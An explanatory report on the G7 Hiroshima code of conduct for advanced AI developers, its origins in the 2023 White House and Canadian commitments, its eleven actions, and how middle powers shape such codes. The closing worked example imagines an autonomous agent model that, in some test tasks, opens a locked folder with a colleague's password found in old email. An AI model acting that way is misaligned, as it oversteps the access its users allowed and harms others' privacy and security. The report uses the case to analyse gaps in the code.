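# International codes of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and how middle powers shape them

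## What a code of conduct for AI developers is, and who the middle powers are

A code of conduct for AI developers is a published list of what companies commit to do when they build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023, groups of governments have written several such codes for the small number of companies that make the most capable models. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published the best known one on 30 October 2023. It is usually called the Hiroshima code, after the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, lets companies publish accounts of how they apply the code. The European Union has since written its own code, which is backed by a statute.

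Most of the companies that these codes address are American or Chinese, but their models also affect many other countries. Codes are one of the few ways the governments of those countries can try to influence how the models are made.

### Codes and their neighbours

The OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001) defines codes of conduct as "commitments voluntarily made by companies, associations or other entities" that set standards for doing business. The OECD compared 246 of them, from retailers' rules on child labour to mining firms' promises to restore their sites. Individual companies had issued 118, trade associations 92, partnerships of groups such as charities and unions 32, and intergovernmental organisations only 4. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that the AI codes are unusual in being written by governments for companies to adopt. One precedent is the OECD's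 Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments recommend voluntary standards to firms that operate in or from their countries.

A principle states an aim without specifying how to achieve it. The usual example is the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental document on AI, backed by all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, and addressed to governments rather than firms. A code is more specific about what to do. The G7 issued the Hiroshima code together with a set of guiding principles, and the code turns those principles into actions for companies to take.

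A technical standard is narrower and more exact. A standards body writes it in enough detail for an auditor to check a product or an organisation against it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Using a standard is voluntary until a contract or a law refers to it, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference.

Treaties bind the states that ratify them and reach companies mainly through the laws those states then pass. They are also slow to take effect. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Signing only signals an intention to be bound, and the convention needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, to enter into force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories,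 including the United States, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification. The EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and regulators and courts can punish breaches. The main example for AI is the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, though its duties apply in stages. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) records that amendments in 2026 delayed the requirements for one group of high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products until August 2028.

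Lawyers call principles, standards and codes "soft law", meaning rules that no court enforces as such. But a court hearing a negligence claim may look at a code to judge what a careful company would have done, and a legislature can copy a code's contents into a statute. For now, soft law predominates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collected provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, from nineteen countries and the EU. Only 22 percent were in binding law.

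### Which systems the codes cover

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or computer code. Schwab and colleagues describe the Hiroshima process as the first multilateral effort to define its scope by capability. Earlier texts covered AI systems in general and distinguished among them, if at all, by use.

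The G7's definition sets no numerical threshold, so what it covers changes as the technology advances. But a second-tier company cannot tell from the text alone whether it is covered.

The narrower term "frontier model" commonly means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some legislators define it by the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both companies below California's threshold, based on estimates of their computing power. Whether the two companies fall under the G7's looser wording is debatable.

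The codes are meant mostly for developers, who build a model or an application. A hospital or bank that uses one in its own work is a deployer and has different responsibilities.

### Five parts of any code

Two codes with nearly the same wording can have very different effects. Comparing them requires knowing who drafts and endorses each code, what endorsers are expected to do, how others can find out whether they comply, and what happens if they do not. The three codes in this table are invented.

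| | Code A: a bare pledge | Code B: a code with public reports | Code C: a code with legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafts it** | Five companies, shortly before a summit | Officials from several governments, after consulting companies | Experts whom a regulator appoints under a statute |
| **Who endorses it** | The same five companies | Any organisation that wishes to | Developers that sell in the regulator's market; those that decline must meet the statute another way |
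| **What it asks** | "Test models responsibly" | Test for a list of dangers before release and publish a summary | Test for a list of dangers by agreed methods and send the full results to the regulator |
| **Reporting and verification** | None | A yearly questionnaire, which each company answers for itself | The regulator can demand documents and test the model |
| **What follows from a breach** | Bad press, if anyone notices | Removal from the public list of participants | An order to correct the fault, or a fine |

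In Code A, the companies control every row. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the leading laboratories' real pledges for this, since the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and revise the terms alone. Having governments draft the code, as in Code B, removes only part of the problem, because the companies still judge their own compliance.

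The wording of the third row limits what anyone can do in the fourth, because no outsider can establish whether a company tested "responsibly". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. These promises also did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers first had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the staff who need it.

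Reporting and verification are also easy to confuse. A company reports when it describes its own conduct, and verification means that someone outside the company checks whether the description is true. Code B has plenty of reporting but no verification. Its questionnaires show what companies choose to state about themselves, which has some value but is not evidence of compliance.

Older codes show how a breach can be punished without a statute. One North American retailer in the OECD's collection reserved the right to suspend orders from any factory that broke its rules, and the threat was credible because the retailer was the factory's customer. A government has similar leverage over an AI developer only if it regulates the developer's market or buys a lot from it, and few governments do either on a scale that would matter to a frontier developer.

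### Why governments began with voluntary codes

Governments turned to codes of conduct partly because they could issue them faster than laws. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments wanted to show some response. The G7 issued a code less than six months after opening its process. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024.

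Governments also did not know what they would be regulating, because nobody could say with confidence what the next models would be able to do or which tests would reveal it. A law that required the wrong test would have been hard to undo. The Hiroshima code, reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA, is described in its text as a "living document" for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that companies were to keep their promises to the White House until regulation on the same issues came into force.

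The number of companies was also small. Seven firms, all American, joined the first White House round in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A government can negotiate with seven firms together, which it could not do with every food manufacturer. Governments outside the United States, however, had to deal with models that foreign companies built and that they could not license or tax at the source. A voluntary code let them address those companies directly.

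Making the code voluntary also let the G7 members agree on a text without settling their differences over regulation. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post in October 2023 described the EU as at the forefront of regulation, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach. Each jurisdiction can apply the code's actions in its own way. Wang and colleagues count this among the merits of voluntary measures, along with the room they give companies to try different methods.

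The standing objection is that a company may promise only what it already does. The government then gets an announcement and the company gets some credit for responsibility, but the company's practices stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn of this illusion. The objection is hard to test because that requires knowing how the company would have behaved without the pledge. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 percent on evidence public by the end of 2024, but this does not settle the question. They counted only what companies had published, so a company can score low because it did not report what it did, and it can also score high for practices that predate the pledge. They recommend that companies publish what they have done on each commitment, for instance six months after signing, partly to make clear whether anything changed. This seems a modest request, but the 2023 promises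 to the White House did not include it.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff and cannot make law. Its presidency passes to a different member each year. The government that holds it hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda, so it can raise a subject that the next presidency can abandon. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, a page on a Japanese government site, lists the process's texts under the presidencies of Japan (2023), Italy (2024) and Canada (2025). France holds the presidency in 2026.

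The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides continuity that the G7 lacks. It has 38 member states and a permanent secretariat that gathers data, drafts standards and reviews policy. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 committed to consulting the OECD as it developed monitoring tools. Since February 2025 the OECD has run the questionnaire through which organisations report, but it cannot fine a company that answers badly or not at all.

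### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on international relations have long used the term "middle power" without agreeing on what it means. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian scholar Giovanni Botero, who placed a class of states between the great and the small, and finds no accepted criteria or list today. Higgott (2026) explains that scholars disagree partly because some define the group by position (size, wealth, military strength) and others by behaviour, such as a habit of building coalitions around a single issue. De Bhal (2023), in *Rethinking 'middle powers' as a category of practice*, thinks the search for an essential definition has held the subject back, and studies how governments use the label instead.

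Writers disagree about whether G7 members are middle powers, which is the practical question for AI codes. Patrick uses the term broadly enough that it could cover most of the G20 apart from the United States and China, including Canada, France and Japan. O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf, in *Middle Powers*, reserve it for countries that have positioned themselves between the United States and China without committing fully and formally to either. Their thirteen case studies include Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, but no G7 member. Higgott calls it somewhat cavalier to count France and Germany, and adds that if they qualify, Japan and South Korea arguably do too.

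Writers on AI mostly define middle powers broadly, because the United States and China are so far ahead of every other country in the field. Chatham House, a London research institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still aim to influence its development and governance. Its list includes Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies the label to Europe, Japan and South Korea. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, groups the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore together but acknowledges that they differ somewhat. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power more precisely, as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in negotiations. Their definition does not require wealth, so it includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as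 well as France.

What middle powers have achieved depends on which states count as middle powers. If Japan counts, a middle power launched the Hiroshima process and chaired the drafting of its code. Under the narrower definition, which excludes Japan, middle powers only supported the code once it was finished. This report uses the broad definition, under which a middle power is any state other than the United States and China with enough economic, technical or diplomatic weight to affect international rules. That includes both Japan and Chile, but only Japan is in the G7, and G7 membership may matter more for influence over a code than being a middle power.

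A smaller state has few or no frontier developers and a small market, and it seldom takes part when governments draft codes. Population is a poor guide to which states fit this description. Singapore has about six million people, yet it ranks third in the 2024 list of national AI capacity that Chatham House reproduces, ahead of the United Kingdom, France and Japan. Kenya has the lowest composite score for weight and capacity among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, and it is drafting some of the group's most demanding duties for AI providers.

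## 2023: how the G7 came to write the Hiroshima code

Japan put AI on the G7's agenda before the leaders met in Hiroshima. On 29 and 30 April 2023, it hosted the group's digital and technology ministers in Takasaki. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) from that meeting includes an action plan to make members' tools for trustworthy AI work together. According to a Jiji news agency report in Arab News, the G7 aimed for common standards, including for risk assessment, while accepting that members' own rules differed. The same compromise appears in the later texts.

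On 20 May the leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. In the communiqué, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted it, they asked for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" in a G7 working group, but not for a code of conduct. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and other foreign information manipulation, and responsible use.

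### The White House commitments

The White House published the first detailed list of promises. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that the seven companies of the July round accepted. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

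The commitments that mentioned particular models were narrow in scope, covering only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never released a model above that level would have had little to do under those commitments.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that the administration consulted the six other G7 members and fourteen other countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Singapore, while developing the commitments. It does not state what those governments asked for or whether the text changed as a result.

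In the July document, the administration also said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI worldwide. At that point the G7 leaders had asked only for discussions.

### The OECD's questionnaire and the September draft

Japan's AI Strategy Council, which advises the government, published a schedule for the process on 4 August, according to a page in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. Under this schedule, ministers would receive a summary of an interim report in September.

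The OECD secretariat prepared the background for the talks by sending G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI and writing up the answers in July and August. The members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They hoped for higher productivity, more innovation, better health care and help with the climate crisis. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states in its abstract that it "helped inform and structure" the G7's talks. This is the OECD's account of its own work, but it is plausible, since the ministers adopted the report as the basis for their common position. The questionnaire gave the negotiators a list of problems on which the members already agreed. Several of these, including copyright and disinformation, had been on the leaders' list in May, so the exercise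 probably confirmed the agenda more than it changed it.

The G7 ministers met by video on 7 September 2023, from 20:00 to 21:00 Japan time (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). In their statement, they committed their governments to writing a code for organisations that develop advanced AI and listed ten principles it might be based on. Officials had presumably settled the text beforehand, since an hour is hardly enough to negotiate one.

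Eight of those ten principles correspond one for one to the eight White House commitments. One of them repeats a phrase from the American text, asking companies to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The other two principles cover risk management policies and international technical standards, though the White House text also touches on standards. The ministers said they would "continue to consider" intellectual property and data protection, which had become the eleventh principle by the end of October.

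The wording also became somewhat stronger between September and October. Under the draft, developers were to "endeavor to" find and fix vulnerabilities after release. The final version dropped "endeavor to" and added incidents and patterns of misuse to what developers should find and fix. It also extended the first principle, which had mentioned only measures before deployment, to the whole life of a system.

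The European Commission surveyed stakeholders in October, and CERRE (2023) used the survey to recommend that the G7 adapt the EU's risk-based approach to generative AI.

### Canada's code

Canada was writing its own code at the same time. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched it on 27 September. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes the code as "a critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, and as support for Canada's part in the G7 talks.

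The code has eighteen measures under six headings: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. It covers the "managers" who run a system as well as its developers, whereas the White House commitments address only developers. Developers of systems that the public can use face the most demanding measures. They must commission third-party audits before release, describe the types of training data they used, and offer a free and reliable way to detect content the system generated.

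The first signatories included Cohere, Coveo, Ada, BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus. A copy of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) from 2 November lists 14 signatories. More organisations, including IBM and CGI, joined in December (Government of Canada, *More organizations sign on to Canada’s voluntary AI code of conduct*, 2023), and six others, including Intel and the bank CIBC, followed in March 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). The current page lists 46 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). None of the seven companies in the first White House round is among them, although Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation. Canada thus obtained stricter promises on audits and training data than the White House had, but not from the companies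 that led the field.

In *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*, Hemmadi (2023) reported that Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, refused to support the code and mocked it as a product of delusions about existential risk. Two days before the launch, 45 organisations and academics had published an open letter that compared the code to "a statement of principles" and objected that it left out privacy. *What We Heard*, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, reports that some consultation participants doubted companies would follow a voluntary code at all. The ministry counts 92 respondents and describes the consultation as open to the public, whereas Hemmadi called it closed.

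The bill for the planned law died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, according to *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* by the law firm MLT Aikins. Under the 2023 version of the code, firms were to apply its measures "in advance of binding regulation" under that bill. The current version omits the phrase, and the code, which the government wrote as a stopgap, has become a standing arrangement.

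### Which wording reached the Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders released the finished code on 30 October. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened two days later. The code shares much of its wording with the two national texts but leaves out some of their promises.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Canada, September 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
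|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Test whether systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Malicious use in general | Test whether systems can "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| **Self-replication** | Models that "make copies of themselves" | Nothing | Models "making copies of themselves" or training other models |
| **Rewards for reporting flaws** | Companies commit to "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Feedback channels for third parties | Organisations are "encouraged to consider" the same three rewards |
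| **Origin of AI content** | "An identifier of the service or model that created the content" | A free and reliable detection method | The same identifier, in the same words |
| **Staff training** | Nothing comparable | Training so that staff are "familiar with their duties" | The same phrase |
| **Outside checks before release** | External red-teaming | Third-party audits, for public systems | "Independent external testing" as one of several methods |
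| **Training data** | Nothing | Publish a description of the types used | Manage data quality; no promise to publish |
| **Copyright** | Nothing | Nothing | "Appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property |

The American text came out three months before the code, so the code almost certainly borrowed the wording they share. The code's passage on cyber capabilities, as the Hiroshima AI Process publishes it, keeps the White House's aside that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The passage on insider threats is also nearly identical in the two texts.

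The G7 made the borrowed promises weaker in some places and broader in others. Companies had told the White House that they "commit"; the code mostly uses "should" or "are encouraged to", often with "as appropriate" attached. But the code adds three dangers to test for: nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It also asks developers to consider threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation; the eight American commitments mention none of these threats. On intellectual property, the American commitments cover only the protection of companies' own model weights, while the Hiroshima code also asks companies to respect other people's intellectual property.

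Canada's influence is harder to establish. The Canadian and Hiroshima codes contain nearly identical sentences on staff training and similar passages on assessing cybersecurity risk. Canada published its code a month before the G7 did, but Canadian officials were negotiating in the G7 throughout, so either text could have borrowed from the other. The Hiroshima code lacks the audits and the description of training data, the measures that made Canada's code stricter than the American text.

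In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) found that all three texts call for companies to share information about dangerous capabilities, but that none requires them to do so before deploying a model. People outside the company might therefore learn of a danger only after it had reached the public.

### The disagreement over binding rules

The G7 members had different kinds of law in mind. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) groups the EU's AI Act with Canada's bill because both set requirements across all industries. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were leaning towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. The Biden administration described its commitments as a first step towards "binding obligations".

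The September statement let each jurisdiction apply the principles through "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments" or both. The October code kept that freedom but no longer listed these options (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023).

Some of the code's vocabulary looks European. It refers to placing systems "on the market", a standard term in EU product law that does not appear in the White House text, and it repeatedly recommends a "risk-based approach". But it does not adopt the AI Act's method of sorting uses into classes and attaching duties to each.

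### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

In their statement of 30 October 2023, issued with the code, the G7 leaders also told ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year and to consult governments and others beyond the G7, including in developing economies. The code was already finished, so this consultation could affect only later work.

They adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework at an online meeting on 1 December, with Junji Suzuki, Japan's communications minister, in the chair, as Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) reports. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) lists its four parts:

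1. the OECD's report on generative AI
2. the International Guiding Principles
3. the International Code of Conduct, which is the Hiroshima code
4. project-based cooperation, for example on ways to authenticate content and counter disinformation

Much of this was already public. The new parts were the projects and a version of the principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI. That version repeats the eleven principles for developers, to be followed where relevant, and adds a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy.

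The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 thanks "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part in consultations but names none. Its work plan for 2024, under Italy's presidency, was to seek support from more governments, propose ways of monitoring companies, and set up a website listing the organisations that commit to the code. The leaders met online on 6 December, joined by President Zelenskyy of Ukraine, according to the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023). They backed the framework and, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, urged AI developers and users to support the principles and the code.

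### How much Japan shaped the result

No Japanese company was among the fifteen that made promises to the White House, so Japan could not contribute commitments from its own frontier developers. Its documented role was as chair, hosting the meetings, setting the schedule and bringing seven governments and the EU to an agreed text. The G7's statements from September to December do not attribute any sentence to a particular member.

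Participants gave Japan more credit. In September the White House credited "Japan's leadership" of the process. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement from one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, praised Japan for using its presidency to start a wide-ranging review. The ministers called the framework "the first successful international framework" of its kind, and in February 2024 the Japanese government published an article about the process titled "Leading the Global Challenge". Everyone quoted here had a stake in the code's success, and none of them identified a passage that Japan had written. Inflection AI also observed that the code builds on the White House commitments, and the code's wording supports this.

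The best textual evidence for Japan's influence is the treatment of copyright and disinformation. Both were on the leaders' list in May, under Japan's presidency, and both are in the code but not in the White House commitments. But the OECD found that countries across the G7 shared these worries, so another member may have pressed just as hard to include them.

The United States announced in July that it wanted an international code, so one with much the same technical content would probably have appeared under a different chair. Japan's chairmanship more likely affected where the code was negotiated. Because a G7 process already existed when the United States sought partners, six other governments and the EU could negotiate additions to the American promises, and the OECD was available to take up the monitoring afterwards.

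## The eleven actions of the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code is short. The copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes has a preamble and eleven numbered actions, each with a one-sentence heading and some explanation. The headings are broad, and the details of what a developer should do are in the explanations. Most of the wording there is still advisory, and developers "commit" to something in only three actions, those on risk testing, security and research.

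The preamble contains the code's only outright prohibition. It tells organisations not to build or release advanced AI systems in ways that weaken democratic values, are especially harmful to people or groups, help terrorists, promote crime or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

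Action 1 is the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using several kinds of test and both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release. They should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later trace how the system came about. The action then names seven kinds of risk to which developers "commit to devote attention", "as appropriate":

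- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to design, acquire or use, including for groups other than states
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- risks to health and safety, including those that arise when systems interact or use tools, for example to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
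- models that copy themselves or train other models
- risks to society and individuals, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including help with disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

The largest harm on the code's list of risks is to a city, a community or a field of activity, and the list gives self-replication no more weight than bias. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, a news report in the Australian publication Information Age, therefore reads too much into the entries on weapons and self-replication when it treats them as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence.

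The list has no entry for systems that escape human control by means other than copying themselves. But the chair's statement from a G7 ministers' meeting in October 2026 mentions unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

A commitment to "devote attention" to a risk is weak, since a developer could arguably meet it by discussing the risk briefly and deciding not to test for it. Red-teaming is the only testing method named in the action, which also does not specify how independent outside testers must be or how much access they should get.

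Action 2 covers the period after release. Developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and says that, where appropriate, a wide range of people should be able to report problems. The action does not define an incident, set a deadline for repairs or mention withdrawing a model. It also assumes that the developer can still observe and change the system. A developer can do this with a model that runs on its own servers, but much less so with one whose weights anyone can download, a case the code does not discuss.

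### Public reports, shared information and risk policies

Under Action 3, the most concrete of the eleven, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for deployers and users to understand. The suggested contents are details of safety, security and human-rights evaluations, the system's capacities and limitations, its effects on safety and society, and the results of the red-teaming that informed the decision to move it beyond development. Outsiders can check whether a report exists and covers these four topics, but the topics are only examples, and each company decides which releases are significant. There is also no deadline, so a company could publish its report a month after releasing the model.

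Under action 4, developers should "work towards" sharing information with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. This includes evaluation reports, safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that agree on common standards and practices. The action specifies no authority to contact, so a developer that discovers a danger has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Under the action, such reporting should also protect intellectual property, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to withhold an evaluation report.

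Action 5 is worded somewhat more firmly, since organisations "are expected to" establish and disclose policies on governance and risk management. These should cover the whole life of a system "where feasible", and companies should update them regularly and train staff in them. Where appropriate, companies should also disclose privacy policies, including for users' prompts and the system's outputs. A company could carry out this action by publishing a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But a much vaguer document would also be enough, because the action does not include stating which results would stop a release. In Seoul in May 2024, companies first promised to set such thresholds.

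### Security and the marking of AI-generated content

Under Action 6, developers should protect weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against both intruders and their own staff. They should keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access", have a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security regularly. Their programmes for detecting insider threats should be consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This is the action's clearest standard, but it depends on each company's existing practice, so a company that guards its secrets badly has a low standard to meet. The action also does not specify what kind of attacker the defences should withstand, although a state intelligence agency and a disgruntled contractor call for very different precautions.

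Action 7 asks for watermarks or other marks of origin "where technically feasible". The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from their system. The G7 also encourages them to label systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. The White House commitments covered only sound and images. The Hiroshima code refers to content in general, which would include text, but a developer can answer that text is too hard to mark reliably.

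### Research, global challenges, standards and data

In action 8, organisations commit to research on safety, security and trust and to investment in tools that reduce risk. The examples range from protecting children to countering disinformation, and the action also mentions AI's effects on the environment and climate. It sets no minimum for spending, either as a sum or as a share of the budget. A company could probably count much of the work it already does to make its products reliable towards this commitment.

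Under Action 9, developers should prioritise systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", notably the climate crisis, global health and education. They should also support digital literacy and work with civil society to choose the problems. A large developer is unlikely to fail this action, since it could cite a single medical project as evidence. No company is likely to read "prioritize" literally, which would mean putting such work ahead of commercial products.

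Action 10 encourages companies to help develop and, where appropriate, use international technical standards, including those for watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. This action may matter more than it appears to, because standards, once developed, could supply details that the other actions lack, such as how to run a test and report the result.

Action 11 covers training data. The G7 encourages developers to manage data quality to reduce harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Possible measures include training techniques that preserve privacy and tests of whether a system divulges confidential data. Developers should also "comply with applicable legal frameworks", which they must do anyway, though copyright requirements vary by country.

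### The guiding principles and the twelfth principle

The G7 issued two sets of guiding principles alongside the code. The set for developers, also dated 30 October 2023, has the same eleven headings with shorter explanations. It omits the code's list of seven risks, its suggested contents for transparency reports, and its passages on insider threats and staff training. The code is weaker on training data, however. According to the principles, "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported", whereas the code lists transparency only among measures that developers "could" take. The preamble to the principles also rules out systems that "enable" criminal misuse, while the code's preamble rules out those that "promote" it. The difference matters because a general-purpose model can easily enable a crime that its developer has done nothing to promote.

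The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, adopted in December 2023, extend the same headings to deployers and users, though the G7 acknowledged that only developers can carry out some of them. For example, a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient records can secure its own systems, watch for errors and protect personal data, but it cannot red-team the model during training or build a watermark into it. The text does not specify which principles apply to which kind of organisation.

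The twelfth principle, which has no counterpart in the code, gives sensible advice but doesn't limit how anyone uses a system. It asks all these actors to improve their own digital literacy, training and awareness and, where appropriate, other people's. This includes understanding how advanced AI can worsen existing risks, such as the spread of disinformation, or create new ones. It also encourages them to cooperate and share information on emerging risks and vulnerabilities. The hospital, for example, would teach staff where the summaries tend to go wrong and tell the supplier about new kinds of error.

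Canada has tried to make the principles more practical for small companies. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), draws on a G7 online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which together attracted more than 260 participants from 26 countries.

### A worked example: releasing a model that works alone

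Suppose a company has trained a model that can work for a day without supervision. Given a goal, it writes and runs programs, searches the web and sends email from the user's account. The company endorses the Hiroshima code and wants to follow it.

| Stage | What the code asks (action) | What the company has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Manage data quality and respect privacy and copyright (11); secure the weights (6); keep records of data and decisions (1) | How strong the security should be |
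| **Use by its own staff** | Test at several checkpoints (1) | Whether internal use counts as "deployment"; action 3 asks for reports only on releases |
| **Testing before release** | Test for cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and the other named risks, partly with outsiders (1) | Which tests to run, for how long, and what access to give outsiders |
| **Decision on release** | Reduce the risks so that none is "unreasonable" (1); apply its own risk policy (5) | What level of risk is unreasonable |
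| **Release** | Publish a report with red-teaming results (3); mark content where feasible (7) | Whether to publish the report before or after release |
| **After release** | Monitor, record incidents and fix faults (2); share information (4) | Whom to tell, how quickly, and when to withdraw the model |

The hardest decision is whether to release the model. Suppose outside testers give it 200 day-long office tasks, and in three of them it opens a locked folder using a colleague's password that it found in an old email. None of the seven named risks quite fits this behaviour. The closest entry, on tool use, is about health and safety. But the heading of action 1 covers risks in general, so the company should still respond. It adds a safeguard and repeats the tests, and the model now does this once in 200 tasks.

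The code does not specify whether that is good enough, or whether to judge the risk per task or across all use. The second question matters a great deal here because, if customers give the model 100,000 tasks a day and it behaves as it did in the tests, it will misuse a password about 500 times a day. One company might release the model to everyone, another might limit it to a few customers with close monitoring, and a third might hold it back. All three could cite the code in support if they had tested the model, taken some measures to reduce the risk and recorded what they did.

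The email function raises a smaller difficulty. Action 7 encourages labels that let "users" know when they are interacting with an AI system. The person using this model already knows that, but the people who receive its emails may not, and it is debatable whether they count as users.

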